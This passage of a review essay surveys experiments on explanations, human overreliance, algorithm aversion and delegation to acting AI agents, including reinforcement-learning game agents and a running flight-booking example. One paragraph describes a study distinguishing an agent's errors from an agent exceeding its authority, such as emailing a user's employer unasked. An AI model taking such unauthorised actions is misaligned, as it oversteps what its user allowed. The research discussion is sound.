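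One remedy is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are interventions that make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies them to an AI's plans, traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did.

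However, Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that chooses its approval screen by customer ratings may therefore pick one that lets more errors through. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others, so the same screen might help some travellers and only annoy others.

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so these results need not mean that people are too lazy to use explanations. In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance. In some conditions, explanations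 reduced it.

Some explanations are easier to check than others. Finding a way through a large maze takes time, but if the AI draws its route, a person can quickly see whether it runs into a wall. A list of features that influenced an AI's estimate of a car's price can't be used to check the estimate this way, because the price may be wrong even if the car's age really did influence the AI. For the flight assistant, the completed date field is more like the drawn route, while "best value for your preferences" is more like the list of features.

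This account also gives companies two ways to reduce overreliance. They can force people to make an effort, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, or they can make errors easier to find. The second option should annoy people less, but it requires an explanation that people can check against something they already know or can see.

### Two opposite effects of transparency

Matschak and colleagues' car experiment suggests that the same explanation can both protect people from bad advice and make them more likely to follow it. The researchers counted how often each participant gave up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one, which happened about once per participant over the twelve cars. They then used a statistical model to examine how explanations might affect the number of these harmful switches.

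Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. In the model, greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches (−0.26). But participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. These two indirect routes totaled +0.43, so the overall association between transparency and harmful switches was positive (+0.17).

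Responsibility is the more interesting route for acting agents. A person who feels that the AI is responsible for the result has less reason to check it, and an agent that completes the whole task may encourage that feeling. Matschak and colleagues also suspect that explanations could make it seem safe to delegate without much monitoring. Their experiment involved only advice, so it can't show whether this happens.

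The evidence for the separate routes is also weaker than it appears in the model. The experiment randomized only the explanations. Participants reported perceived transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, and someone who had just followed the AI several times may have called it competent to justify following it. The explanations had no clear overall effect on harmful switches. The correlation between the two was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

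The AI was also unusually inaccurate. It originally classified 98% of cars correctly, but Matschak and colleagues altered some of its input data until it was right only half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two options. Participants received no feedback that could have revealed this. Trust in such an AI is bound to do harm, but the same trust in the original version would have helped people far more often than it misled them.

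### What the reviews say is missing

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experimental papers on explanations. Many of the experiments used written scenarios, mock-ups or a hidden person who played the part of the AI. These methods let researchers control how often the system is right, but participants often never dealt with a working AI. Reinhard and colleagues call for new types of explanation for generative AI and agents, and for research on how explanations affect delegation over time.

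Raees and Papangelis found similar gaps in the 22 studies they reviewed. Twenty used novices, often on tasks that had little to do with their expertise. Researchers have also rarely studied how reliance develops with continued use, or what happens when people can contest or change a system's output. All three definitions of appropriate reliance in the review assume that the person makes the final decision, so experiments in which people hand the decision to an AI need different measures.

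Samu and colleagues also criticise the field for relying on single-session studies. One exception in their review is an interview study of logistics planners who had used an AI system for a long time. The planners came to trust the system as they learned what to expect from it and as it reduced their workload, but frequent updates and inconsistent behaviour weakened their trust. A single session can't show these changes in trust, which may matter for agents whose developers often replace the underlying model.

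Haag's average gain of 0.09 also provides little evidence about explanations that come after a task or that help people predict what an AI will do, because of how Haag selected studies. To make the studies comparable, Haag left out 19 reports in which participants received no explanation during the task, including some in which it came only afterwards. But a later explanation is often all that the user of an acting agent gets. Haag also excluded 15 reports for reasons such as asking participants to predict the AI's answer. Being able to predict an AI's answers is little help in classifying a car, but it is useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent shop alone.

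### Where the standard experiment stops fitting

In the standard experiment, a mistake on one case does not affect the next, so researchers can calculate an error rate. In a twenty-step flight booking, however, a date misread at step two makes the later steps wrong too. If the traveller missed the error, a researcher counting by step would record nineteen instances of overreliance, while one counting by task would record a single instance. Neither count shows whether the traveller could have noticed the error at step two or only on the payment page.

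In most of these experiments, people also see the advice before they decide, so those who spot bad advice can choose another answer. But if an agent has already bought the wrong non-refundable ticket, a traveller may keep it despite knowing it is wrong. If researchers count every uncorrected action as reliance, they can't distinguish this traveller from one who never noticed the error. Experiments with agents therefore need to record whether people detected an error as well as whether they did anything about it.

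The traveller may also have no first answer, because people delegate the search to avoid doing it. A researcher therefore usually cannot compare the result with what the traveller would have chosen alone. Asking for a choice beforehand would allow that comparison, but it would also make people think about the task first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, and it could make them supervise the agent better than they would in ordinary use.

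Finally, the standard experiment needs a known right answer. Researchers can check in their data whether a car is worth more than $15,000, but whether a 6 a.m. flight is a good choice depends on the traveller. They can plant clear errors, such as a wrong date, but catching those does not show that people would notice a poor choice that meets every instruction.

The lack of a clear right answer also limits what people learn from experience. A traveller will find out about a wrong date, perhaps at the airport, but may never hear of a cheaper fare the assistant missed. After fifty bookings, the traveller could be good at spotting wrong dates and still not know how often the assistant pays too much.

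## Experiments on letting AI decide

*Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) reviews 29 publications with 84 experiments on *algorithm aversion*, the reluctance to use algorithms instead of people even though the algorithms often perform better. The influences it identifies include the algorithm's agency, its performance and how much people are involved.

To find out whether authority itself puts people off, an experimenter has to keep the system the same and change only whether it advises or decides. Comparing software that supports a doctor's diagnosis with a self-driving car would show little about the effect of agency, because the two differ in almost every other way.

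### Aversion and appreciation

In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included predicting how popular songs would be and who would be attracted to whom. This *algorithm appreciation*, the opposite of algorithm aversion, weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. According to the summary quoted in Collins's *Algorithm aversion*, experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

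*Who is the Expert?* produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in another by changing only how it described the person and the algorithm.

In their 2020 review, Jussupow and colleagues treated algorithm aversion as a biased assessment. *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2024) defines it as a preference for humans over algorithms in decision-making. Appreciation is a preference for algorithmic over human advice. The newer definition of aversion leaves open whether the preference is a mistake. For example, a traveller who prefers a human travel agent because a person will answer the phone at 3 a.m. isn't necessarily biased.

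The 2024 paper also classifies decisions by whether people are evaluating algorithms, human advisers, their own judgment or some combination of these. This matters for agents that act, because a flight assistant usually replaces the traveller's own search, not a travel agent's. Logg and colleagues' results suggest that people's appreciation of algorithms is weaker when the alternative is their own judgment.

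In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz and colleagues found that people avoided algorithms more often when a decision had more serious consequences, even though the algorithm was the more reliable method.

### Control and better outcomes

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) varied a system's authority while keeping the rest of its description the same. Participants read about an algorithm and a human expert side by side and rated which they would rather use, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each either gave advice that needed the participant's approval or made the decision and carried it out automatically. Each was also described as producing either a better or a worse outcome. The three samples add up to 631 people, although the abstract gives 841.

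In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. The second offered the same returns on £1 of real money. In the third, participants imagined a dating service that picked a partner for them with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows the average ratings, where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the algorithm.

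| Experiment | Algorithm promises worse → better outcome | Algorithm decides → only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.57 → 4.97 | 3.49 → 3.99 |
| Real £1 investment | 3.07 → 5.11 | No significant difference |
| Imagined dating service | 2.89 → 4.19 | 2.66 → 4.36 |

People accepted the algorithm less when it decided than when it advised, at least in the two imagined settings, and the same was largely true of the human expert. In the dating experiment, losing the final say moved ratings 1.70 points away from the algorithm and 1.69 points away from the human expert. When the algorithm only advised and the human expert decided, participants leaned towards the algorithm (5.55). They seem to have objected more to losing control than to machines, although they slightly preferred the human expert when both offered the same control.

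The experiment with real money is weak evidence that control stops mattering once the stakes are real, because it also reduced the stakes from a tenth of a monthly income to £1, which the researchers supplied. Either change could explain the result. How much control matters relative to outcomes also depends on the options the researchers chose. A return of 21% instead of 3% is a strong reason to give up control, and people might care more about control if the choice were between 9% and 10%.

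Booking a flight resembles both settings, because anyone can check whether a fare is below €300, but travellers differ on whether a 6 a.m. departure is acceptable.

In healthcare surveys cited in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people accepted AI more readily when it assisted professionals than when it replaced them, which is consistent with the results from the imagined scenarios. But replacing a doctor also leaves the patient without one, so these surveys don't isolate the effect of who makes the decision.

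### Adjusting the result

People can also keep some control by adjusting what an algorithm produces. Schaap and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found, according to its subtitle, that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. If a slight change is enough, people may value having some control even when it gives them little power to correct errors.

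Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that involving a person increased the uptake of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy. *Impact of the Decoy Effect on Algorithm Aversion* calls for remedies that preserve the quality of an algorithm's predictions.

If people's adjustments make an algorithm's forecasts less accurate, allowing them is worthwhile only if it persuades enough additional people to use the algorithm. In an invented example, people's own forecasts miss by 20 points on average, the algorithm's forecasts miss by 10, and the adjusted forecasts miss by 12. If 40% of people accept the fixed version and 80% accept the adjustable one, adjustability reduces the average error from 16 points to 13.6. But if 80% would have accepted the fixed version too, adjustability increases the average error from 12 points to 13.6.

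An agent's action is harder to adjust than a forecast. A traveller can lower a forecast by five points, but buying a ticket is all or nothing. Adjusting an agent means changing its instructions, spending limit or next step, and any of these changes can affect later steps.

### Explaining the system before people delegate

An explanation of how a system usually decides can still inform the choice to delegate. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*. For each case, professionals either made a prediction themselves or handed it irrevocably to an AI without seeing its answer. The researchers showed a random group how the AI generally makes predictions and told the others nothing about its logic.

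In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments, and the ten most accurate won €50 each. The explanation was a set of plots showing how each of eight features affected the AI's predictions on average. For example, the AI predicted higher prices for very old and very new buildings and lower prices for buildings from the 1960s.

The second experiment had 200 participants who worked in finance or insurance, and the analysis covered the 152 who passed attention checks. For each of 30 loans, participants predicted whether the borrower had repaid it. In the table, overconfidence is the share of predictions that participants expected to get right minus the share they got right.

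| | Estate agents: unexplained AI | Estate agents: explained AI | Finance workers: unexplained AI | Finance workers: explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 43.3 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Cases delegated | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Combined result | Average error €335,426 | Average error €183,929 | 63.2% right | 66.0% right |

Without explanations, the estate agents expected to get about 54% of prices right to within 10%, but they got 11%. Explanations lowered their expectations to 44%, but did not significantly change their actual score, which was 14%. Their opinion of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly either. The explanations mainly lowered their opinion of their own ability, bringing it closer to their actual performance.

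The estate agents also seem to have chosen better which apartments to delegate. If explanations had raised the delegation rate but left the average errors on delegated and retained apartments unchanged, the combined error would have fallen to about €290,000, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. It fell to about €184,000. However, these averages come from three apartments per person, and with errors this large, a few expensive apartments could shift them considerably.

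The remaining apartment served as a check on whether the explanations had taught the agents to price apartments better. The agents had to decide whether to delegate it before seeing any of its features, so they couldn't judge how hard it would be to price. Better pricing skills should still have improved their predictions, but the predictions did not improve. Von Zahn and colleagues conclude that the agents became better at recognising cases they would get wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference in the effect of explanations between the two kinds of case was only marginally significant.

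The AI alone had an average error of €113,524, so the agents would have done even better by delegating everything. This also helps explain why losing confidence was useful. If the AI had been worse than the agents, the same loss of confidence could have led them to delegate work they should have kept.

The same risk appeared on a smaller scale among the finance workers. On loans that people usually misjudged, explanations reduced confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%. On loans that they usually judged well, confidence fell from 69.8% to 66.2%, although people in an earlier test had judged 80.5% of those loans correctly. Explanations therefore reduced justified confidence as well as overconfidence, but they increased delegation significantly only on the harder loans.

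Von Zahn and colleagues think that an explanation can make people notice aspects of a task they had overlooked. In the second experiment, confidence fell mainly among participants who saw little similarity between the AI's approach and their own. But the researchers did not vary this similarity. Participants rated it after seeing the explanation, so those who saw little similarity may have differed from the others in other ways.

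Explanations also raised the estate agents' trust in the AI by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The increase in trust accounted for about 31% of the rise in delegation but not for the better division of cases.

People may also delegate because they expect the AI to be right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were more likely to hand over a decision when this belief was stronger. This held for grammar, travel and image questions, though the link was weaker for images, where people already delegated often.

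These results are more encouraging than the average result for explained advice. One plausible reason is that a general explanation given beforehand can't make a particular wrong answer sound convincing. But neither experiment gave people the AI's answers as advice, so the results can't show that explanations help more with delegating than with using advice.

### Varying authority and explanation together

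A direct test of whether explanations affect acceptance differently when a system decides than when it advises would need at least four groups, with and without explanations for each role. If explanations raised acceptance of the adviser from 80% to 85% and of the deciding system from 50% to 65%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 20, an interaction effect of 10 points. Few experiments seem to vary both authority and explanation.

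Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, come closest. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and the UK, who then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The advisers differed in whether they recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and whether they argued from those values:

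- One matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.
- Another recommended the favoured option for reasons based on a competing value.
- The last argued from the participant's own values for the opposite option.

When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the last adviser most often, in 40% of choices. For new, hypothetical tasks, they could choose an adviser, or no one, to consult, to draft a message for their review, or to act for them. They chose no one in 12% of cases for consulting and 38% for acting.

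The new tasks also shifted their preferences among the advisers. Compared with the original choice, preferences moved by 12.9 percentage points from the last adviser towards the one that matched both recommendation and reasons. People may welcome a challenge from an adviser but want an AI that handles a task to reach the conclusion they favour. However, the new tasks included consulting as well as acting, so the shift can't be attributed to greater authority alone. Every adviser also gave reasons, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would reduce the 38%.

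Research on fairness has also combined some of these factors. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of explanations, human oversight and contestability (the chance to challenge a decision). *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study, in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. But a person who considers an automated decision fair may still not want to let AI make the next one.

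Explanations may also do little to answer objections unrelated to a system's opacity. In *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) used experiments with real incentives to study the wish for human discretion in moral decisions. They point to evidence that people may reject an algorithm's decisions without doubting their quality. Someone who thinks a person should make a decision won't necessarily change their mind after learning how the machine makes it.

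### One prediction or an open-ended task

The estate agents delegated one price at a time, so the AI could do nothing worse than get a price wrong. An agent with an open-ended task can also do something that nobody authorised. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. The researchers wanted to distinguish dissatisfaction with the agent's errors from dissatisfaction when it exceeded its authority. For example, a traveller might be happy with the flight an assistant booked but angry that it emailed their employer to ask for the day off.

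An open-ended task also needs instructions, which may not cover everything the person wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 people could guide an AI agent that chose between lotteries for them. They also made their own choices in 13 similar pairs of lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use those choices to measure the AI's accuracy. This method suits short, repeatable choices better than holiday planning, which few people would want to do twice.

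Another difference is that delegating saved participants no effort. Von Zahn and colleagues required them to predict every case, including those they delegated, so that nobody would delegate just to finish sooner. This made the results easier to interpret, but it removed one of the main reasons for using an agent.

In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), users could delegate part of a task by choosing which operations to carry out themselves and which to give to an agent. Reading a record is harmless but deleting one is hard to undo, so recording who performs each operation can show where people want to keep control. Earlier research cited in the paper found a strong preference for AI that assists over AI with full control, but it relied on what people said they wanted.

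The explanations that helped the estate agents would be difficult to reproduce for an AI flight assistant. The estate agents and their AI used the same eight features, so people could compare its logic with their own one plot at a time. A flight assistant has no comparable list of features, because it also has to interpret the request, choose websites and fill in forms. A plot of how it weighs price against departure time might help a traveller decide whether to let it choose a fare, but would not show that it sometimes enters the wrong date.

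## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

Much of the research on explaining agents that act uses agents that learn to play games by reinforcement learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define this as the problem of learning behaviour through trial and error in a changing environment. Games make agents easier to study because a computer can play Pac-Man thousands of times, the software records every move, and the researcher knows what counts as winning.

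### How such an agent chooses

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the agent's situation at one moment. For a self-driving delivery van, this might include its position, the fuel in its tank and the traffic around it. An *action* is something the van can do next, such as joining the motorway. During training, the software gives the van a *reward* after each action, a number that is positive for results the designers want and negative for results they don't. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the van takes in each state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the whole trip, so the van may accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

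Many of these agents estimate a value for every action, written Q(s,a), which is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. After training, the agent typically takes the action with the highest value. In most recent agents, a neural network calculates the values, and a result such as "motorway 3, town road 2" doesn't show why the motorway scored higher.

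### Four kinds of explanation

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the input that most influenced an action. One way to make such a map is to change one part of the input at a time and recalculate the agent's values. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) did this for an agent that played a simple strategy game. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy or changed an object's health by 30%. The more the agent's values changed, the more brightly they coloured the object. If an agent choosing a van's route lowered the value of the motorway from 3 to −1 when the fuel gauge fell from half to a quarter, the map would highlight the gauge. It wouldn't show whether fuel mattered because of its price or because the van might run out.

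*Reward decomposition* splits the value into parts. The designers sort the rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate value for each type c:

Q(s,a) = Σ Qc(s,a)

Suppose the van's rewards concern only time and fuel.

| | Time | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A: motorway | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Action B: town road | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| A minus B | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The van takes the motorway because it gains 2 points on time and loses only 1 on fuel, which a user can see from the lengths of the bars. Unlike most other explanations, the bars add up to the number that decided the choice, but they cover only what the designers chose to reward. If the designers set no penalty for noise, no bar will show that the motorway route passes a hospital.

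Another approach is to summarise how the agent behaves in general. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, made short videos of an agent's most important moments, much as a football scout might watch a player's highlights. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = largest Q(s,a) − smallest Q(s,a)

At the junction above, the importance is 1. At the last petrol station for 200 kilometres, stopping might be worth 4 and driving on might be worth −20, so the importance is 24 and that moment goes into the video. Amir and Amir's program played 50 games and kept five clips of 40 game states each. A second version compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary, so that the video doesn't show five nearly identical escapes.

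Amir and Amir point out that the formula works badly when an agent has many possible actions, because the worst action may be one the agent would never consider. Importance also depends on the agent's estimates. A van that has not learned that it can run out of fuel would rate the petrol station as unimportant, and the summary would leave out the mistake its owner needs to see.

A *causal chain* connects an action to a goal through the action's effects. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explained the actions of an agent that played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The researchers first specified by hand which things in the game affect which others. For example, supply depots affect army size, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. A program then estimated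 the strength of each effect from records of the agent's training.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the chain of effects from the action to the goal, reporting only the beginning and the end if the chain is long. To explain why the agent did *not* build barracks, it also works out when barracks would have been the better choice. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent had one depot and would have built barracks with three. The program therefore explains that the agent chose a depot because having more depots would help it destroy more of the enemy.

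### Describing and predicting an agent

Researchers develop methods for explaining reinforcement learning much more often than they test them on people. A survey that Towers and colleagues cite found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on the topic.

Anderson and colleagues ran one of the more thorough studies, with 124 people who had no background in AI. Participants watched an agent decide which quarter of a map to attack. Some saw only the game, and others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack before seeing the agent's choice and its explanation, so their predictions tested what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

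Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanation. The two kinds of explanation seemed to help people notice different things about the agent. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps.

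The bars also showed that the agent wrongly expected heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned this because it sometimes attacked friends at random during training. It no longer attacked friends unless it had no other option, so the fault was hard to see in its behaviour. Eight participants noticed it, all of whom had seen the bars. Most people who saw the bars missed the fault, but a developer looking for errors could still benefit if a few people noticed it.

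Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. One person without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both tried to consider everything and guessed wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At some other decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right.

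Madumal and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They split 120 people into four equal groups, which watched clips of the StarCraft agent and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. In the table, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

| What participants saw with the clips | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 68% |
| More detailed causal explanations | 63% |
| A list of the variables an action was likely to increase | 56% |
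| No explanation | 53% |

The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than both the list and no explanation. The detailed version was not, which fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that more information can hinder people. The test also suited the explanations well, because in four of the eight clips the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain that participants had already seen. They did slightly worse on the other four.

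More recent studies also report better predictions, with some reservations. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, tested a causal method on eight experts in strategy games. The experts answered eight out of eight correctly with the causal graphs and four out of eight without them. Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory, since eight answers per condition can't establish much. The comparison condition also had tools for looking back at earlier moments of the game and seeing scores for each input.

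*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) studies teams of agents that each decide for themselves. Participants saw a map on which a task had failed, with an explanation of the conditions the team had not met, and then answered questions about a second map. They did better with this explanation than with one that covered only individual agents. The result may be relevant to products with several sub-agents.

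In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, a set of if–then rules that stood in for the original agent. They had to work out which move the tree would choose. This tests whether people can read the rules, not whether they can predict the original agent, which is harder. The tree played better than the agent, so the two can't always have made the same moves.

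### Recognising what an agent is trying to do

People can often guess an agent's next move without knowing its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. One learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, another to survive and the last to lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and had to identify the agent's goal. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

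| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The saliency maps misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that matter for a goal may be different for people and neural networks. The summary of rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent predicted negative rewards.

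The two explanations about the future did best, which makes sense when the question is about a long-term goal. The video shows what the agent tends to do but not why. No participants watched the agent play without an explanation, so it isn't clear whether the video was better than that. The two better methods also appear in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

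### Choosing between agents

Amir and Amir studied a decision closer to delegation. They trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents, chose one to play for them and earned 10 cents if they picked the better one.

In the first experiment, 40 people chose between agents more accurately after watching clips of important moments than after watching the first few clips of a game. The early clips were particularly misleading when the choice was between the best agent and the worst. The best agent took more risks early on, and people seem to have mistaken this for bad play. The important moments also beat randomly selected clips overall, though the difference was clear only when the choice was between the middle agent and the best. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the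 version that avoids similar clips helped people tell the two weaker agents apart. These results suggest that trying an agent on a few ordinary tasks may give a company's customers a poor idea of how it handles difficult ones.

An agent may also change after a person has chosen it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 participants correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software proposed an updated agent, which could be better or worse than the old one. One group was only told of the update, which took effect automatically. The others decided which agent to keep after watching the old and new ones side by side on the grid where they had just made corrections, a random grid, or the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

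When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference rejected the update 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board rejected it 42.0% of the time, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm. The two groups differed little when the update was helpful. The familiar board did help people judge whether the agent had improved on that particular board.

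The method requires a way to score the results. Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had decided how many points each ball was worth and told the participants. A company could compare two versions of a flight assistant on price in the same way, but comparing them on convenience would be harder.

### Satisfaction and confidence

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much they helped. In Towers and colleagues' study, participants said they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified nearly twice as many goals with the video. With the sentence, their "very confident" answers were right less often than random guesses would have been, though there were only 48 such answers.

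Solomon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall satisfaction between the three kinds of demonstration. Participants did think, correctly, that the familiar board showed them more clearly how their corrections had changed the agent. But the group that saw it still accepted more than half of the harmful updates. Amir and Amir's participants were also better at choosing agents when shown important moments rather than random clips, but they weren't consistently more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

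Participants' opinions of an explanation sometimes match how well they perform with it. Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations led to better predictions than the list of variables, and participants also rated them as more complete, sufficient and satisfying. Their ratings for understanding were not significantly higher, even though the prediction test was meant to measure understanding.

### Trust and delegation

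Madumal and colleagues expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more. They asked participants how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed, and found no significant differences between the groups. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Madumal and colleagues also suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case unchanged trust would not mean that the explanations had failed.

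Some later studies measure trust in the explanation more than trust in the agent, and a person can trust an accurate explanation of an agent that performs badly. Experts in Zhang and colleagues' study gave average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but the questions were about how well the causal graphs captured the agent's behaviour, and there were no ratings from people without the graphs. *ReShap* likewise asked people how much they trusted the decision tree.

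After the five rounds, Solomon and colleagues let participants choose whether to play the next game themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus of up to £1 that depended on the score. People who had seen the boards with the largest differences delegated most often, but the difference was clear only in comparison with the random-board group. In the largest-difference group, people who delegated had better agents than people who didn't, and the other groups showed no such pattern. This looks like a step towards calibrated reliance, but whether delegating was the right choice also depended on how well each person would have played, and participants on average considered the agent worse than themselves.

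### Causal explanations and faithfulness

Heinrich and colleagues connect this research to whether people will adopt AI agents. They start from the premise that people accept a system less when it is prescriptive and autonomous, which agrees with the experiments on authority by Schaap and colleagues. They evaluated explanations of reinforcement-learning agents both with functional tests and with people.

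The functional tests revealed problems with the faithfulness of causal explanations. Heinrich and colleagues also compared how useful descriptive, generative and causal explanations seemed to people. The results differed between predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it, so developers can't assume that an explanation that seems useful for one will seem useful for the other. Perceived usefulness, like the satisfaction ratings above, may also differ from how much an explanation helps.

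A person can predict what an agent will do without understanding why. The van's owner may learn from a month of trips that it always takes the motorway after 5 p.m. and still not know the reason. On a public holiday, the van should stay in town if it takes the motorway to avoid traffic, but it may still take the motorway if the habit comes from a quirk of the training data.

Causal explanations may be unfaithful because they usually come from a second, simpler model of the agent. In a test without participants, Madumal and colleagues' model correctly predicted up to 94.7% of agents' actions in StarCraft II, but at most 56.9% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements it couldn't handle well. Zhang and colleagues' model predicted 86% of actions in a simplified strategy game, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree.

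Even a perfect score would not show that the model gives the agent's real reasons. Zhang and colleagues say their graphs aim to match the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. Suppose the causal explanation is that the van takes motorways to save time, while the van's neural network responds to blue road signs. The explanation will predict every trip correctly as long as blue signs mark the fastest roads, but it will fail when a blue sign marks a closed road, which is probably when the owner most needs it.

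### From small games to real consequences

In games, researchers can know the right answer, which is rare in real tasks. Towers and colleagues knew each agent's goal because they had written its reward, and Amir and Amir knew which agent was better from its scores. This makes games useful for identifying explanations that only feel helpful. If a method can't help people distinguish an agent rewarded for surviving from one rewarded for dying, it needs much more evidence behind it before anyone relies on it for a delivery van.

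Success in a game is harder to generalise to an agent like the flight assistant, which can type anything into a web form. Pac-Man has at most four moves at any moment. StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ possible actions, by one estimate that Anderson and colleagues cite, so they built their own game instead. Madumal and colleagues used StarCraft II but reduced its actions to four. The flight assistant may also have gone through some reinforcement learning, but a language model normally chooses its next step by generating text, without a separate value for each alternative. It therefore has no reward bars to display and no values to compare using Amir and Amir's formula.

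The participants also had little at stake. Bonuses were at most 90 cents in Amir and Amir's experiments and £1 in Solomon and colleagues'. Most participants judged recordings, and nobody had to stop an agent before it did something irreversible. Sessions lasted from about 14 minutes to two hours. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, as Vasconcelos's maze experiments suggest, but months of uneventful supervision could make them less careful.

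Real tasks may be easier in one respect, because people are often familiar with them. Anderson and colleagues' participants had to learn an invented game before they could judge how an agent played it, whereas most travellers can already recognise a bad connection. An explanation that confuses people in an unfamiliar game might work better when they can compare it with their own experience.

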